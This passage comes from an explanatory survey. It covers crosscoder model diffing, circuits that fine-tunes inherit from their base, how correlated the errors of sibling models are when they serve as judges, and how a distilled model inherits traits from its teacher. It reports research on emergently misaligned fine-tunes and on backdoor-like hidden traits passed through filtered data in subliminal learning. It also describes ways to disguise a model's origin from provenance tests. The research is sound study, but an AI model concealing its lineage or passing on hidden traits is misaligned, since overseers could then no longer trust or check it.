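Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how such features can arise by mistake. To keep its dictionary sparse, the original crosscoder adds a penalty to its loss equal to each feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even when the base model has the feature in a weaker form. Suppose a feature of strength 1 needs a direction of length 2 in the chat model and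 0.4 in the base, and the loss is the squared error plus the penalty. The loss is lowest when each length is 0.5 below the true one, or zero if that would be negative, so the crosscoder learns lengths of 1.5 and 0. Δ is then 1, and the feature looks new.

The penalty also doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting one shared feature into two. It is the same for one entry with a direction for each model as for two entries that each have a direction for only one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which an entry labeled base-only and an entry labeled chat-only pointed in exactly the same direction.

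In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the original crosscoder method labeled 3,176 features as chat-only. Minder and colleagues tested how well each one, when rescaled, could explain the base model's activations, and found that most were not specific to the chat model. They then trained a crosscoder that drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only a limited number of the strongest features in each batch of text, so a feature split in two takes up two places. Most of the features it labeled chat-only passed the same test.

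The remaining differences affect behavior. When the researchers added the chat version of every feature to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model, they closed 78% of the gap in output probabilities near the start of a response, and 59% over whole responses. Among the new crosscoder's 3,176 features with the highest Δ, the half most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half only 6%. One chat-only feature was active when the user said something false, and several were connected with refusing requests. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

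Over whole responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as its features did. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active in different situations, so counting chat-only features can't show whether fine-tuning adds concepts or changes how the model uses existing ones.

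### Changes that a crosscoder overlooks

Crosscoders can also make two models look more alike than they are. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that narrow fine-tuning often causes small, rare changes in activations that have a large effect on behavior. Ignoring such a change barely increases the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its features to represent what the models have in common.

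A modified crosscoder adds a loss term for how well its dictionary predicts the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 80% of the dictionary's entries for features the models don't share, and uses only those entries for the prediction. The method was tested on ten models with one to nine billion parameters, fine-tuned, for example, to believe false facts or give harmful advice. It found features that changed the trained behavior when researchers strengthened or weakened them. Earlier crosscoders did not find features with comparable effects. If a standard crosscoder finds almost no difference between two siblings, that is therefore weak evidence that they will behave alike.

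*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends it to models with different bases, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Models with different bases can serve as a baseline for how many features siblings share. If siblings had 99% of their features in common and models from different bases had 95%, looking only at the 99% would greatly overstate the effect of sharing a base.

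### One circuit in four Llama models

Dictionaries describe what a model represents, but not how it uses those representations. To identify a circuit, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes, a method called activation patching.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a simple task in which the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then has to name the object in one of them. In the base model, Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some of these heads locate the correct object in the text and pass on its position, and others use that position to retrieve the object.

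The same 72 heads were then tested in three fine-tunes, with the output of each remaining head replaced by its average. Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of heads scored 1% or less.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The base's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
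| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The base model's 72-head circuit survived in all three fine-tuned models and accounted for 88% to 97% of their accuracy. In the two arithmetic models, the circuit alone was more accurate than the whole base model. When Prakash and colleagues searched for each arithmetic model's own circuit, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

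When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the object-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, Llama's accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned model. This could only work if the models encode the information in compatible ways. It also shows that most of the improvement comes from a step the base model already performed.

Patching can also miss changes, because the researchers searched only among attention heads and left the MLP layers, which process each token separately, running in full. If fine-tuning changed those layers, the effect would be mistaken for the work of the surviving circuit. The researchers also studied only one task, on models from 2023, and they say other tasks and models need to be tested to learn whether the result is typical.

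### Reasoning models

More recently, researchers have studied whether reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, also reuse their base models' features and circuits. One common behavior in these models is backtracking, where the model stops partway, writes something like "wait", and tries another approach.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in a Llama-3.1-8B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its larger reasoning model, R1. They ran the base and the fine-tune on the same reasoning texts, averaged each model's activations shortly before a backtrack, and subtracted that model's overall average. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

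Adding the base model's direction to the fine-tune's activations made the fine-tune backtrack much more, about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The fine-tune appears to respond to a signal that the base model also computes but doesn't use to backtrack. The signal is only part of the mechanism, since it was sometimes present when the model didn't backtrack and sometimes absent when it did.

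Venhoff and colleagues tested whether a base model can reason like its fine-tune if it gets outside guidance on when to use each type of reasoning step. They sorted the fine-tune's reasoning into 5 to 15 types of step, such as checking a result, and found a direction in the base model that brings out each type. The base model then wrote the answers. Where its next token differed from the fine-tune's, they used the fine-tune's activations to choose which direction to add. These are the results for four of the nine model pairs on GSM8K.

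| Fine-tune | Training | Base | Steered base | Fine-tune | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating R1's outputs | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Imitating R1's outputs | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | none |

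On three sets of mathematics problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation can teach it new ones. This is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning usually changes a model's weights less.

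Ward and colleagues found that R1-Distill-8B reuses a direction from its base model. Steering the base model with that direction closed none of the gap between the two models, so reusing one feature doesn't mean that the rest of the mechanism was already in the base model.

The steered base model relied heavily on the fine-tuned model, which influenced where to intervene, which type of step to take and how strongly to push. Choosing the type of step at random cut the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs tested, and pushing in random directions made the base model worse. On the two harder problem sets, steering closed only 49% to 60% of the gap for the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results for models trained by imitation could mean that their method failed to find the right directions.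 If their overall account is right, two siblings trained by reinforcement learning would mostly share their reasoning steps and differ in when they use them.

### Three misaligned siblings

Most of these studies compare a fine-tune with its base, but Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three fine-tunes of the same model with each other. They used LoRA to train one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous extreme-sports advice. All three became misaligned on unrelated topics, and Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the same attention heads were responsible.

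For each fine-tuned copy, averaging the difference in activations between one aligned and one misaligned response to each of 50 prompts gave a direction associated with misalignment. The output of one head at a time was then patched from the copy into the original model to measure how far layer 23 moved in that direction. Of the 368 heads tested, the five with the largest effect were kept.

Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If each copy's five had been drawn at random from the 96 heads in layers 17 to 22, where all the selected heads lie, the expected number shared by all three would be about 0.014. But the choices weren't entirely independent, because Haseeb and Tahir used the same 50 pairs of responses for every copy, all written by the medical copy, and the same random seed for every training run.

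Sharing a location also doesn't prove that heads share a function. Haseeb and Tahir cite Li and Subramani, who found substantial overlap between circuits for different tasks. So they tested what the heads do by replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

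| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune unchanged | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Restoring the selected heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports copies, without making the answers less coherent. In the medical copy it removed only about two fifths, so much of that copy's misalignment must come from elsewhere in the network.

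Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the three shared heads' outputs between copies and measured how strongly each copy then preferred a fixed misaligned response to an aligned one. In the finance copy, this preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's, and −0.037 with the medical copy's. The medical copy's heads restored 0.070 of the 0.120 drop, or about 58%. When the restored share was calculated for each prompt and then averaged, the six possible swaps restored between 59% and 119% of the effect, so the heads are at least partly interchangeable.

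The evidence comes from one three-billion-parameter model and nine test prompts, with 16 answers to each prompt in every condition. The swaps affected preferences between written responses, but Haseeb and Tahir didn't show that the swaps have the same effect when a copy writes freely. They also didn't repeat the training with other seeds. Still, the result agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4o copies trained on different bad advice shared a "toxic persona" feature.

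### Identifying a model's base

An operator may need to find out whether two models share an undisclosed base before counting them as separate judges. Provenance tests try to establish this from the models themselves.

The simplest test, given access to the weights, is cosine similarity, which was above 0.99 for the sibling Qwen models that Yang and colleagues blended. Two unrelated 4,096 by 4,096 matrices whose entries are independent and average zero would typically have a cosine similarity within about 1/4,096 of zero.

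Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by reordering the neurons in its hidden layers, which doesn't change the model's answers. The tester can match up the neurons first, as developers do before merging separately trained networks. A more thorough way to hide the origin is to rotate the coordinates of the activations and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. Rotation leaves a matrix's singular values unchanged, so the tester can compare those instead, although unrelated models with the same design might have similar singular values.

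Comparing features is less reliable. Testing whether one model's dictionary works on the other would have missed the link between Gemma v1 2B and its chat version. Fitting a mapping between the activations first would undo a rotation, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models with separate weights could then pass the test too.

A tester who has only the outputs can check whether two models give the same wrong answers more often than unrelated models do. But even near-total agreement, like that between text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, doesn't prove that two models share a base model.

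Enough continued pretraining can wear away the similarity in weights. A new network trained from scratch on another model's outputs doesn't have this similarity, because it never had the other model's weights. It might still copy the other model's mistakes, so even if two models have different bases, their judgments may not be independent.

### When shared machinery leads to shared mistakes

Two siblings that use the same circuit tend to make the same mistake when the circuit gives the wrong result, but their mistakes can differ when they use its result differently. Suppose both inherit a circuit that scores how suspicious a bank transfer looks, from 0 to 10. One sibling flags transfers that score above 3, and the other flags those above 7. Both miss a fraudulent transfer that scores 1. Only the first flags a transfer that scores 5, which is correct if the transfer is fraudulent and a mistake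 if it is honest.

The box experiment shows how much a model's errors can change while a circuit survives. Llama-7B got 34% of the questions wrong and Goat-7B got 18% wrong, so Goat must have correctly answered at least 47% of the questions Llama missed. Both models rely on the same 72 heads, but the correlation between their errors can't be higher than about 0.65. Goat and FLoat were equally accurate, so their accuracies don't rule out that they missed exactly the same questions.

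A base model also makes many mistakes on problems it already has the mechanisms to solve. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter base model for Open-Reasoner-Zero had an error rate of 30.5% on its own and 4.5% with steering that helped it choose when to take each reasoning step. Steering therefore corrected at least 85% of its original mistakes. Models fine-tuned from the same base could correct different mistakes if they learn to use the same steps at different times.

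Shared features and circuits are therefore a reason to expect shared mistakes, especially where the base model lacks a fact or a distinction, but the mistakes still have to be measured. Most comparisons of features average over ordinary text, while a single wrong answer may depend on a few of the features that differ. A more direct experiment would collect questions that two models fine-tuned from the same base answer with the same wrong option, restore or replace the same attention heads in both, and check whether both answers change. If both answers usually changed, and this happened much less often in equally accurate models from different bases, that would be good evidence that the shared mistakes come from inherited circuits.

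## Whether fine-tunes of one base make different mistakes

The most direct test of independence is to give two models the same questions and check whether they miss the same ones. The result is only meaningful next to a baseline. An error correlation of 0.7 between two fine-tunes of one base is disappointing if models from different bases typically have 0.3, but encouraging if they have 0.65 and a single model asked twice has 0.95.

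### Four kinds of pair

A full comparison would measure the error correlation for four kinds of pair, all answering the same questions.

| Pair | What the two have in common | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from one model | All the weights | The random choice of tokens |
| Two seeds of one fine-tune | The base and the fine-tuning data | The order of the examples and other chance details |
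| Two specialists | The base | The fine-tuning data |
| Models from two bases | Perhaps some pretraining text | The weights, and usually the architecture |

The correlation should fall from the top of the table to the bottom. Where specialists land between repeated samples and different bases shows how much independence fine-tuning provides:

independence gained = (ρ_samples − ρ_specialists) / (ρ_samples − ρ_bases)

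A value of 0 means that asking a second specialist is no better than asking the first one again, and a value of 1 means that it is as good as asking a model with a different base.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. Two answers to the same problem had an error correlation of 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. If two specialists fine-tuned from one base had a correlation of 0.80 on this test, they would have gained about a third of the independence that comes from using different models (0.106/0.315).

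Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer. Combining answers from five similarly accurate models gave 6.6% less error than combining answers from each of those models alone, but no mixture improved on the most accurate model.

The correlation between repeated samples depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature zero, a model normally repeats itself and the correlation is 1. Fortuna and Bertalanič used 0.4. Random variation in each model's answers also lowers the correlation between different models. Dividing that correlation, 0.591, by the one for repeated samples, 0.906, corrects for this and gives 0.65. That is close to the 0.64 to 0.67 they found when they compared models' average errors using methods that limit the influence of extreme questions. Spiro reported a correlation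 of 0.77 between forecasting models but no baseline of repeated samples, which is another reason that figure is hard to interpret.

These data don't measure how alike fine-tunes of one base are. Models from the same family were no more alike than other models (0.833 against 0.825, before limiting the influence of extreme questions), but they came in different sizes, so they weren't fine-tunes of one base. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem because their company and architecture labels grouped related models with unrelated ones.

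### Failing on the same case

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. They were thinking of cases such as hiring, where an applicant whom every employer's software wrongly rejects has nowhere else to go. Their measure, which one can call the homogenization ratio, divides how often all the systems fail on the same case by how often they would do so if their failures were independent:

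H = P(all fail) / (product of the individual failure rates)

Suppose two models each fail on 10% of cases, and both fail on the same 6%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1), so the ratio of observed to expected shared failures is 6. A ratio of 1 means the models fail together as often as chance would predict.

The ratio is easy to misread when models differ in accuracy. For two models that each fail on a share p of cases and have an error correlation of ρ,

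H = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

In the example, the correlation ρ is 0.56. With the same ρ, the ratio would be 2.3 if each model failed on 30% of cases and 1.6 if each failed on 50%. A high ratio can therefore come from a low failure rate, so ratios are comparable only between models of similar accuracy.

Bommasani and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to test whether a shared base raises the ratio. One model predicted whether a person was wearing earrings, and another predicted whether the same person was wearing a necklace. The researchers built these pairs of models in three ways: by training a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image model, without changing CLIP itself (linear probing); by fine-tuning all of CLIP; and by training networks of the same design from scratch.

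The networks trained from scratch shared the most failures, followed by the probing models and then the fully fine-tuned ones. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the networks trained from scratch to share the fewest, since they had no common base. They suggest that a network trained only on these photographs picks up their quirks, and that CLIP's much broader pretraining prevents this. If so, two models that share no weights can still fail alike because they learned from the same narrow data.

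The earrings and necklace models are specialists from one base, tested on the same photographs, so this is one of the closest published experiments to the comparison of specialists. But the two models performed different tasks, so neither could have corrected the other's mistakes. The networks trained from scratch also aren't a good substitute for models from a second base, because they had no pretraining.

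The text experiments compared ways of adapting RoBERTa to four classification tasks, including film reviews, news articles and hate speech. One method, BitFit, trains only the bias terms, constants added inside the network much like the vectors in Gröger and colleagues' shift adapter. Linear probing had the highest ratio. BitFit and full fine-tuning had about the same ratio, even though BitFit leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters untouched and full fine-tuning can change all of them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that counting shared parameters is probably the wrong way to think about how much two models share.

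This result says little about whether siblings miss the same questions. The four tasks had no texts in common, so no text could fail in all four. The researchers instead sorted the texts by gender and compared failure rates for the two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and every model fails on 8% of one and 12% of the other. The group version of the ratio is then

(½ × 0.08⁴ + ½ × 0.12⁴) / 0.10⁴ ≈ 1.24

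Models with this ratio could agree on nearly every text or on hardly any. BitFit and full fine-tuning had similar effects on how errors compared between the genders across tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether the two methods lead to errors on the same texts.

Sharing training data had a more consistent effect. Bommasani and colleagues used loan and census records to train models for different predictions, either on the same people or on different people from the same population. Models trained on the same people generally failed together more often, though error rates were almost identical. An operator who wants specialists that fail independently therefore has some reason to fine-tune them on separate data as well.

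### Correlated averages

Li and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune eight more recent open language models with two to eight billion parameters, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. When all eight were trained to classify the same financial news, their errors on individual items were correlated, and this correlation was more widespread than among the image classifiers in the same study. All eight had been pretrained separately or under different developers' programs, so this is evidence about models with different bases rather than fine-tunes of one base.

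Li and colleagues compared fine-tunes of the same base model by fine-tuning each base separately on four text datasets. Bases with higher average error on one of three datasets (financial news, financial tweets and emotional messages) tended to have higher average error on the other two. Error on the fourth task, sorting news by topic, was less closely correlated with the rest.

These are correlations between averages. If the fine-tunes of three bases averaged error rates of 10%, 15% and 20% on financial news, and 20%, 30% and 40% on emotional messages, the correlation across the bases would be 1, whichever questions each fine-tune missed. The results are consistent with Li and colleagues' warning that a defect in a foundation model could spread to everything built on it, but they can't confirm it.

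### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

The clearest evidence that a shared base makes errors more alike comes from BERT. In *BERTs of a feather*, McCoy and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) also repeated the pretraining, running it 25 times on the same text and changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They fine-tuned each base five times per task. They could then compare two fine-tunes of one base with two fine-tunes of different bases while keeping the architecture, pretraining text and task the same.

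| Test | Disagreement, same base | Disagreement, different bases | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 6.4% | 9.9% | 55% |
| HANS, where the shortcut fails | 11.7% | 18.1% | 55% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 5.0% | 6.8% | 36% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 5.0% | 5.9% | 18% |
| RTE (a smaller test like MNLI) | 25.7% | 27.0% | 5% |

Disagreement rose by the same proportion on MNLI and on HANS, whose sentences differ from the training data. Sellam and colleagues emphasize that the gap was larger on HANS, which is true in percentage points.

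The MNLI figures also allow a rough estimate of error correlations, using the same calculation as for McCoy and colleagues' models. The models were right about 84.4% of the time, and the error correlation must be at least about 0.76 for two fine-tunes of the same base and at least 0.62 for two from different bases. At those correlations, any number of same-base models is equivalent to at most 1.3 independent judges, and any number of models from different bases to at most 1.6.

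A new base therefore made the models only slightly more independent. The pretraining of these bases differed only by chance, so models that different companies pretrained on different text might differ more. The comparison also covers only fine-tunes for the same task with different seeds, so it doesn't measure how much models fine-tuned for different tasks diverge.

Sellam and colleagues found that fine-tunes of one base also tend to have similar biases. They tested whether models rely on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The bases' average bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice the 0.05 they would have expected if the choice of base made no difference. When they fine-tuned two of the bases 25 times each, the average scores were 0.37 and 0.57. Averaging the answers of the 25 fine-tunes from the more biased base would have removed most of the random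 variation but kept the bias.

Small changes in the fine-tuning data don't seem to make models fine-tuned from the same base diverge much. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned bases such as GPT-2 and CLIP many times for the same task, varying one thing at a time: the order of the examples, the random tenth of the training data used, or the starting weights of the small classifier added to the base.

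They then tested the models on data unlike the training set, where accuracy was lower. Among networks trained from scratch, agreement usually falls along with accuracy, because the models make different new mistakes. Fine-tunes that differed only in the order or choice of examples agreed more than this pattern predicts, so many of their new mistakes were the same. Two random tenths of a dataset share only about a tenth of their examples, so training on mostly different examples from the same source wasn't enough to prevent this. Only starting the classifier from different random weights reliably made agreement fall as expected, and chat models have no such classifier.

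Saxena and colleagues used LoRA where updating every weight was impractical, and they report that it seemed to show the same trends as full fine-tuning. LoRAs that differ only in their random seeds are therefore unlikely to provide independent judgments. By contrast, language models that the researchers fine-tuned from several different bases disagreed more on unfamiliar data, in line with their lower accuracy.

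### Groups of siblings and groups of bases

If fine-tunes of one base share more errors than fine-tunes of different bases, combining their answers should help less. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ResNet-50 image classifiers. It averaged the predictions within groups of five fine-tunes, then compared groups from one base with groups from five separately pretrained bases. The five bases had the same architecture and were pretrained on the same photographs.

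Groups with five bases were more accurate than sibling groups in all six comparisons, by 0.17 to 2.42 percentage points. The largest gain was on SUN-397, a scene-recognition test, where accuracy rose from 62.23% to 64.65%. The extra bases removed between 4% and 8% of the sibling groups' errors. This modest gain took five times the pretraining and is consistent with the small differences between BERT seeds.

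Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tried to make siblings more different by training them harder. In their best method, they fine-tuned one model normally, copied it, and trained each copy further, often at a higher learning rate. With the best settings, this closed 39% to 81% of the gap in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, the copies together did slightly worse than ordinary siblings.

When Sadrtdinov and colleagues pushed the models further still, the models left the loss basin around the pretrained weights. Each model then lost accuracy, which hurt the groups more than the added variety helped them. The models seemed to overfit the new task and lose what they had gained from pretraining. The researchers leave open whether a better method could take models out of the basin without this damage. But their results show that an operator can't assume training siblings harder will make them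 good independent judges.

Variety mattered more on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Groups whose members had diverged very little gained almost nothing from adding more members. This is a concern for panels of similar fine-tunes, because operators often most need a second opinion on unfamiliar problems.

Larger differences in training can make models' errors much less alike without lowering accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image models with a standard ResNet-50. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. They included only models with 74% to 78% accuracy in this comparison, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't affect the result. The count was lowest when the second model differed only in its random starting weights. It rose with changes to the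 training settings, the architecture and the training objective, and was highest when the second model was trained on a different dataset.

Combining the ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) with the most differently trained model (75.5%) raised accuracy to 83.4%. If the combination was almost never right when both models were wrong, the two models were both wrong on at most about 16.6% of images, and their error correlation was at most about 0.6. CLIP did better on human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on nature.

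These image models don't share a base model, and the most different ones learned from separate, much larger collections of images. Fine-tuning on a few thousand legal documents is a far smaller change. Still, the results suggest that training data matters more than the random seed, so two specialists should be more independent than two runs of one fine-tune with different seeds. How much more independent depends on whether fine-tuning data also affects the specialists outside their own subjects.

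### Comparing specialists on the same questions

One result suggests that fine-tuning can greatly change which mistakes a model makes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared the wrong answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. Most of Meta's Llama models formed a cluster, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct stood apart from every other model, including its own base, Llama-3-70B. The next version, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, did not stand apart.

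A single exception is hard to interpret. Bradley measured similarity with a z-score, which shows how unlikely the agreement would be by chance. It grows with the number of questions both models missed, so it isn't a clean measure of how alike they are. The exception could also have come from how that model was tested. Even if it is real, it compares a fine-tune with its base, and two fine-tunes might differ from the base in the same way.

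Published comparisons of sibling specialists on the same questions are hard to find. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* tracked the covariance of specialists' errors but not their correlation, and Bommasani and colleagues gave each specialist a different task. To make such a comparison, researchers could take two open bases of similar size and accuracy and fine-tune each one three times on medicine and three times on law, with a different seed each time. The resulting 12 models would form 66 pairs.

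| | Same specialty | Different specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Same base | 12 pairs | 18 pairs |
| Different bases | 18 pairs | 18 pairs |

The key comparison is between two pairs of models. The first pair is a medical and a legal model with the same base, and the second is two medical models with different bases. The base matters more than the specialty if errors are more strongly correlated within the first pair, and the specialty matters more if they are more strongly correlated within the second. Asking every model each question several times would supply the baseline of repeated samples.

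Each of the 12 models would answer 2,000 questions in medicine, 2,000 in law and 2,000 in subjects outside both specialties. With error rates near 30%, 2,000 questions are enough to estimate the correlation between two models' errors to within about 0.04. The subjects outside both specialties are the best test of general judgment, because the siblings should be about equally accurate there. In medicine, the legal model might miss 30% of the questions and the medical model only 10%. Their error correlation then couldn't exceed about 0.51, even if the legal model missed every question the medical model missed. The low figure would reflect a difference in skill but could be mistaken for independence.

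The researchers would also have to allow for question difficulty. Hossain and colleagues found that the largest pattern in the errors of ten AI judges, accounting for 29% of the variation, closely followed how many judges had missed each question. They attribute this pattern mainly to difficulty, though a misconception shared by all the judges would produce much the same pattern. One remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty from a separate set of unrelated models and compare pairs of models only on questions of similar difficulty.

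The wording of the task matters too. The second-largest pattern, at 14.5%, separated judges that picked the better of two answers from judges that rated answers on a scale, even within one model family. If the medical models received one prompt and the legal models another, some of the difference between their errors would come from the prompts.

Finally, someone would need to check the answer key wherever nearly all the models choose the same answer and the key marks it wrong. Bradley found seven such questions, with at least 36 of the 37 models agreeing on each. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

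Suppose that, on subjects outside both specialties, errors had a correlation of 0.90 between repeated samples from one model and 0.60 between models from different bases. If two specialists fine-tuned from the same base had a correlation of 0.87, they would have gained a tenth of the independence that different bases provide. An operator who asked both about a statistics problem should then treat their agreement as little better than one model giving the same answer twice. At 0.63, they would have gained nine tenths, and the second specialist would be almost as useful a check as a model from another base.

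## What a model inherits when it is trained on another model's outputs

Two models with different bases can still share mistakes if one learned from the other. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

A student trained on hard labels imitates text that the teacher wrote, while one trained on soft labels learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Soft labels carry more information. If the teacher gives "Paris" 60% and "Lyon" 30%, a hard label records only the word the teacher picked. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each position.

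A student model inherits some traits that a reader could find in the training data, such as the teacher's style, refusals, factual mistakes and even the name it gives itself. It also inherits traits through data that shows no sign of them. Developers can try to filter out the visible traits, but they have nothing obvious to filter for when the traits are hidden.

### Identifying a student's teacher

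In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model's text can be used to identify its teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on the outputs of five larger open models. Choosing the candidate teacher whose text was most similar to the student's was hardly better than guessing. Choosing the one that assigned the student's text the highest probability was also unreliable.

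Grammar was more useful for identifying the teacher. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old model failed" became "determiner, adjective, noun, verb", and collected the most common four-word patterns. A classifier trained on the teachers' patterns then picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% by chance.

Newer methods do much better. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) picked the true teacher from ten candidates for all seven released models it tested, and for about 97% of individual samples. The teacher was DeepSeek's R1 in all seven cases, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method would recognize other teachers.

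A student model's mistakes may not come from its teacher, even when its outputs show which model the teacher was. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a method for tracing the steps in a distilled model's response. The method feeds the response back into the distilled model, the teacher and the student as it was before distillation. If the teacher gives a step much higher probability than the original student does, the method attributes that step to the teacher. Applying this to wrong answers could help distinguish inherited mistakes from those the student would have made anyway.

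### Copied mistakes

A direct way to measure inherited mistakes is to train the same student with and without a teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) did this with classifiers that sort jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added.

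Distillation can make a student model more accurate but less useful as a check on its teacher. Suppose a teacher misses 10 of 100 questions. A student trained without the teacher misses 20, including 4 of those 10. After distillation, it misses 14, including 8 of the 10. Its error correlation with the teacher rises from about 0.17 to 0.63, and it correctly answers only two of the questions the teacher missed, down from six.

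Translation models show a problem similar to the one in these classifiers, which aren't language models. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on a teacher's translations and compared them with models of the same size trained on the original data. Despite never seeing the original data directly, the students memorized more of it, by 3.4% on one measure and 57% on another. They also hallucinated more.

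Whether a mistake passes on depends partly on the training objective. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, fine-tuned teachers to end a list one item early, an error their students almost never made. They then used on-policy distillation with two versions of KL divergence, where T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities the teacher and student give to token v:

forward KL = Σ T(v) ln(T(v)/S(v))

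reverse KL = Σ S(v) ln(S(v)/T(v))

Forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points across four model families. At the reference learning rate, reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points.

The difference arises because the gradient under reverse KL scales with the student's probability of the token. Suppose the only choices are to end the list or continue, and the teacher gives a 90% probability to ending it while the student gives 0.1%. The gradient on the logit for ending the list then has a magnitude of about 0.90 under forward KL and 0.009 under reverse KL.

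Reverse KL may only delay the error. Some students adopted it when trained for longer, and Qwen3 students that already made the error some of the time adopted it within the normal training period. Always choosing the most probable token hid the inherited error in Qwen3, so developers should also test sampled answers.

### Subliminal learning, step by step

Cloud and colleagues described hidden inheritance in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their main experiment has four steps:

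1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, or another animal.
2. The teacher receives a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and continues the sequence with more.
3. A program discards every response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt, and ask it many versions of the question "What is your favorite animal?"

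The student normally starts as the same model as the teacher. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 sequences using a rank-8 LoRA, and the share of its answers that mentioned cats rose from 9.5% to 39.0%. They found no effect for dolphins.

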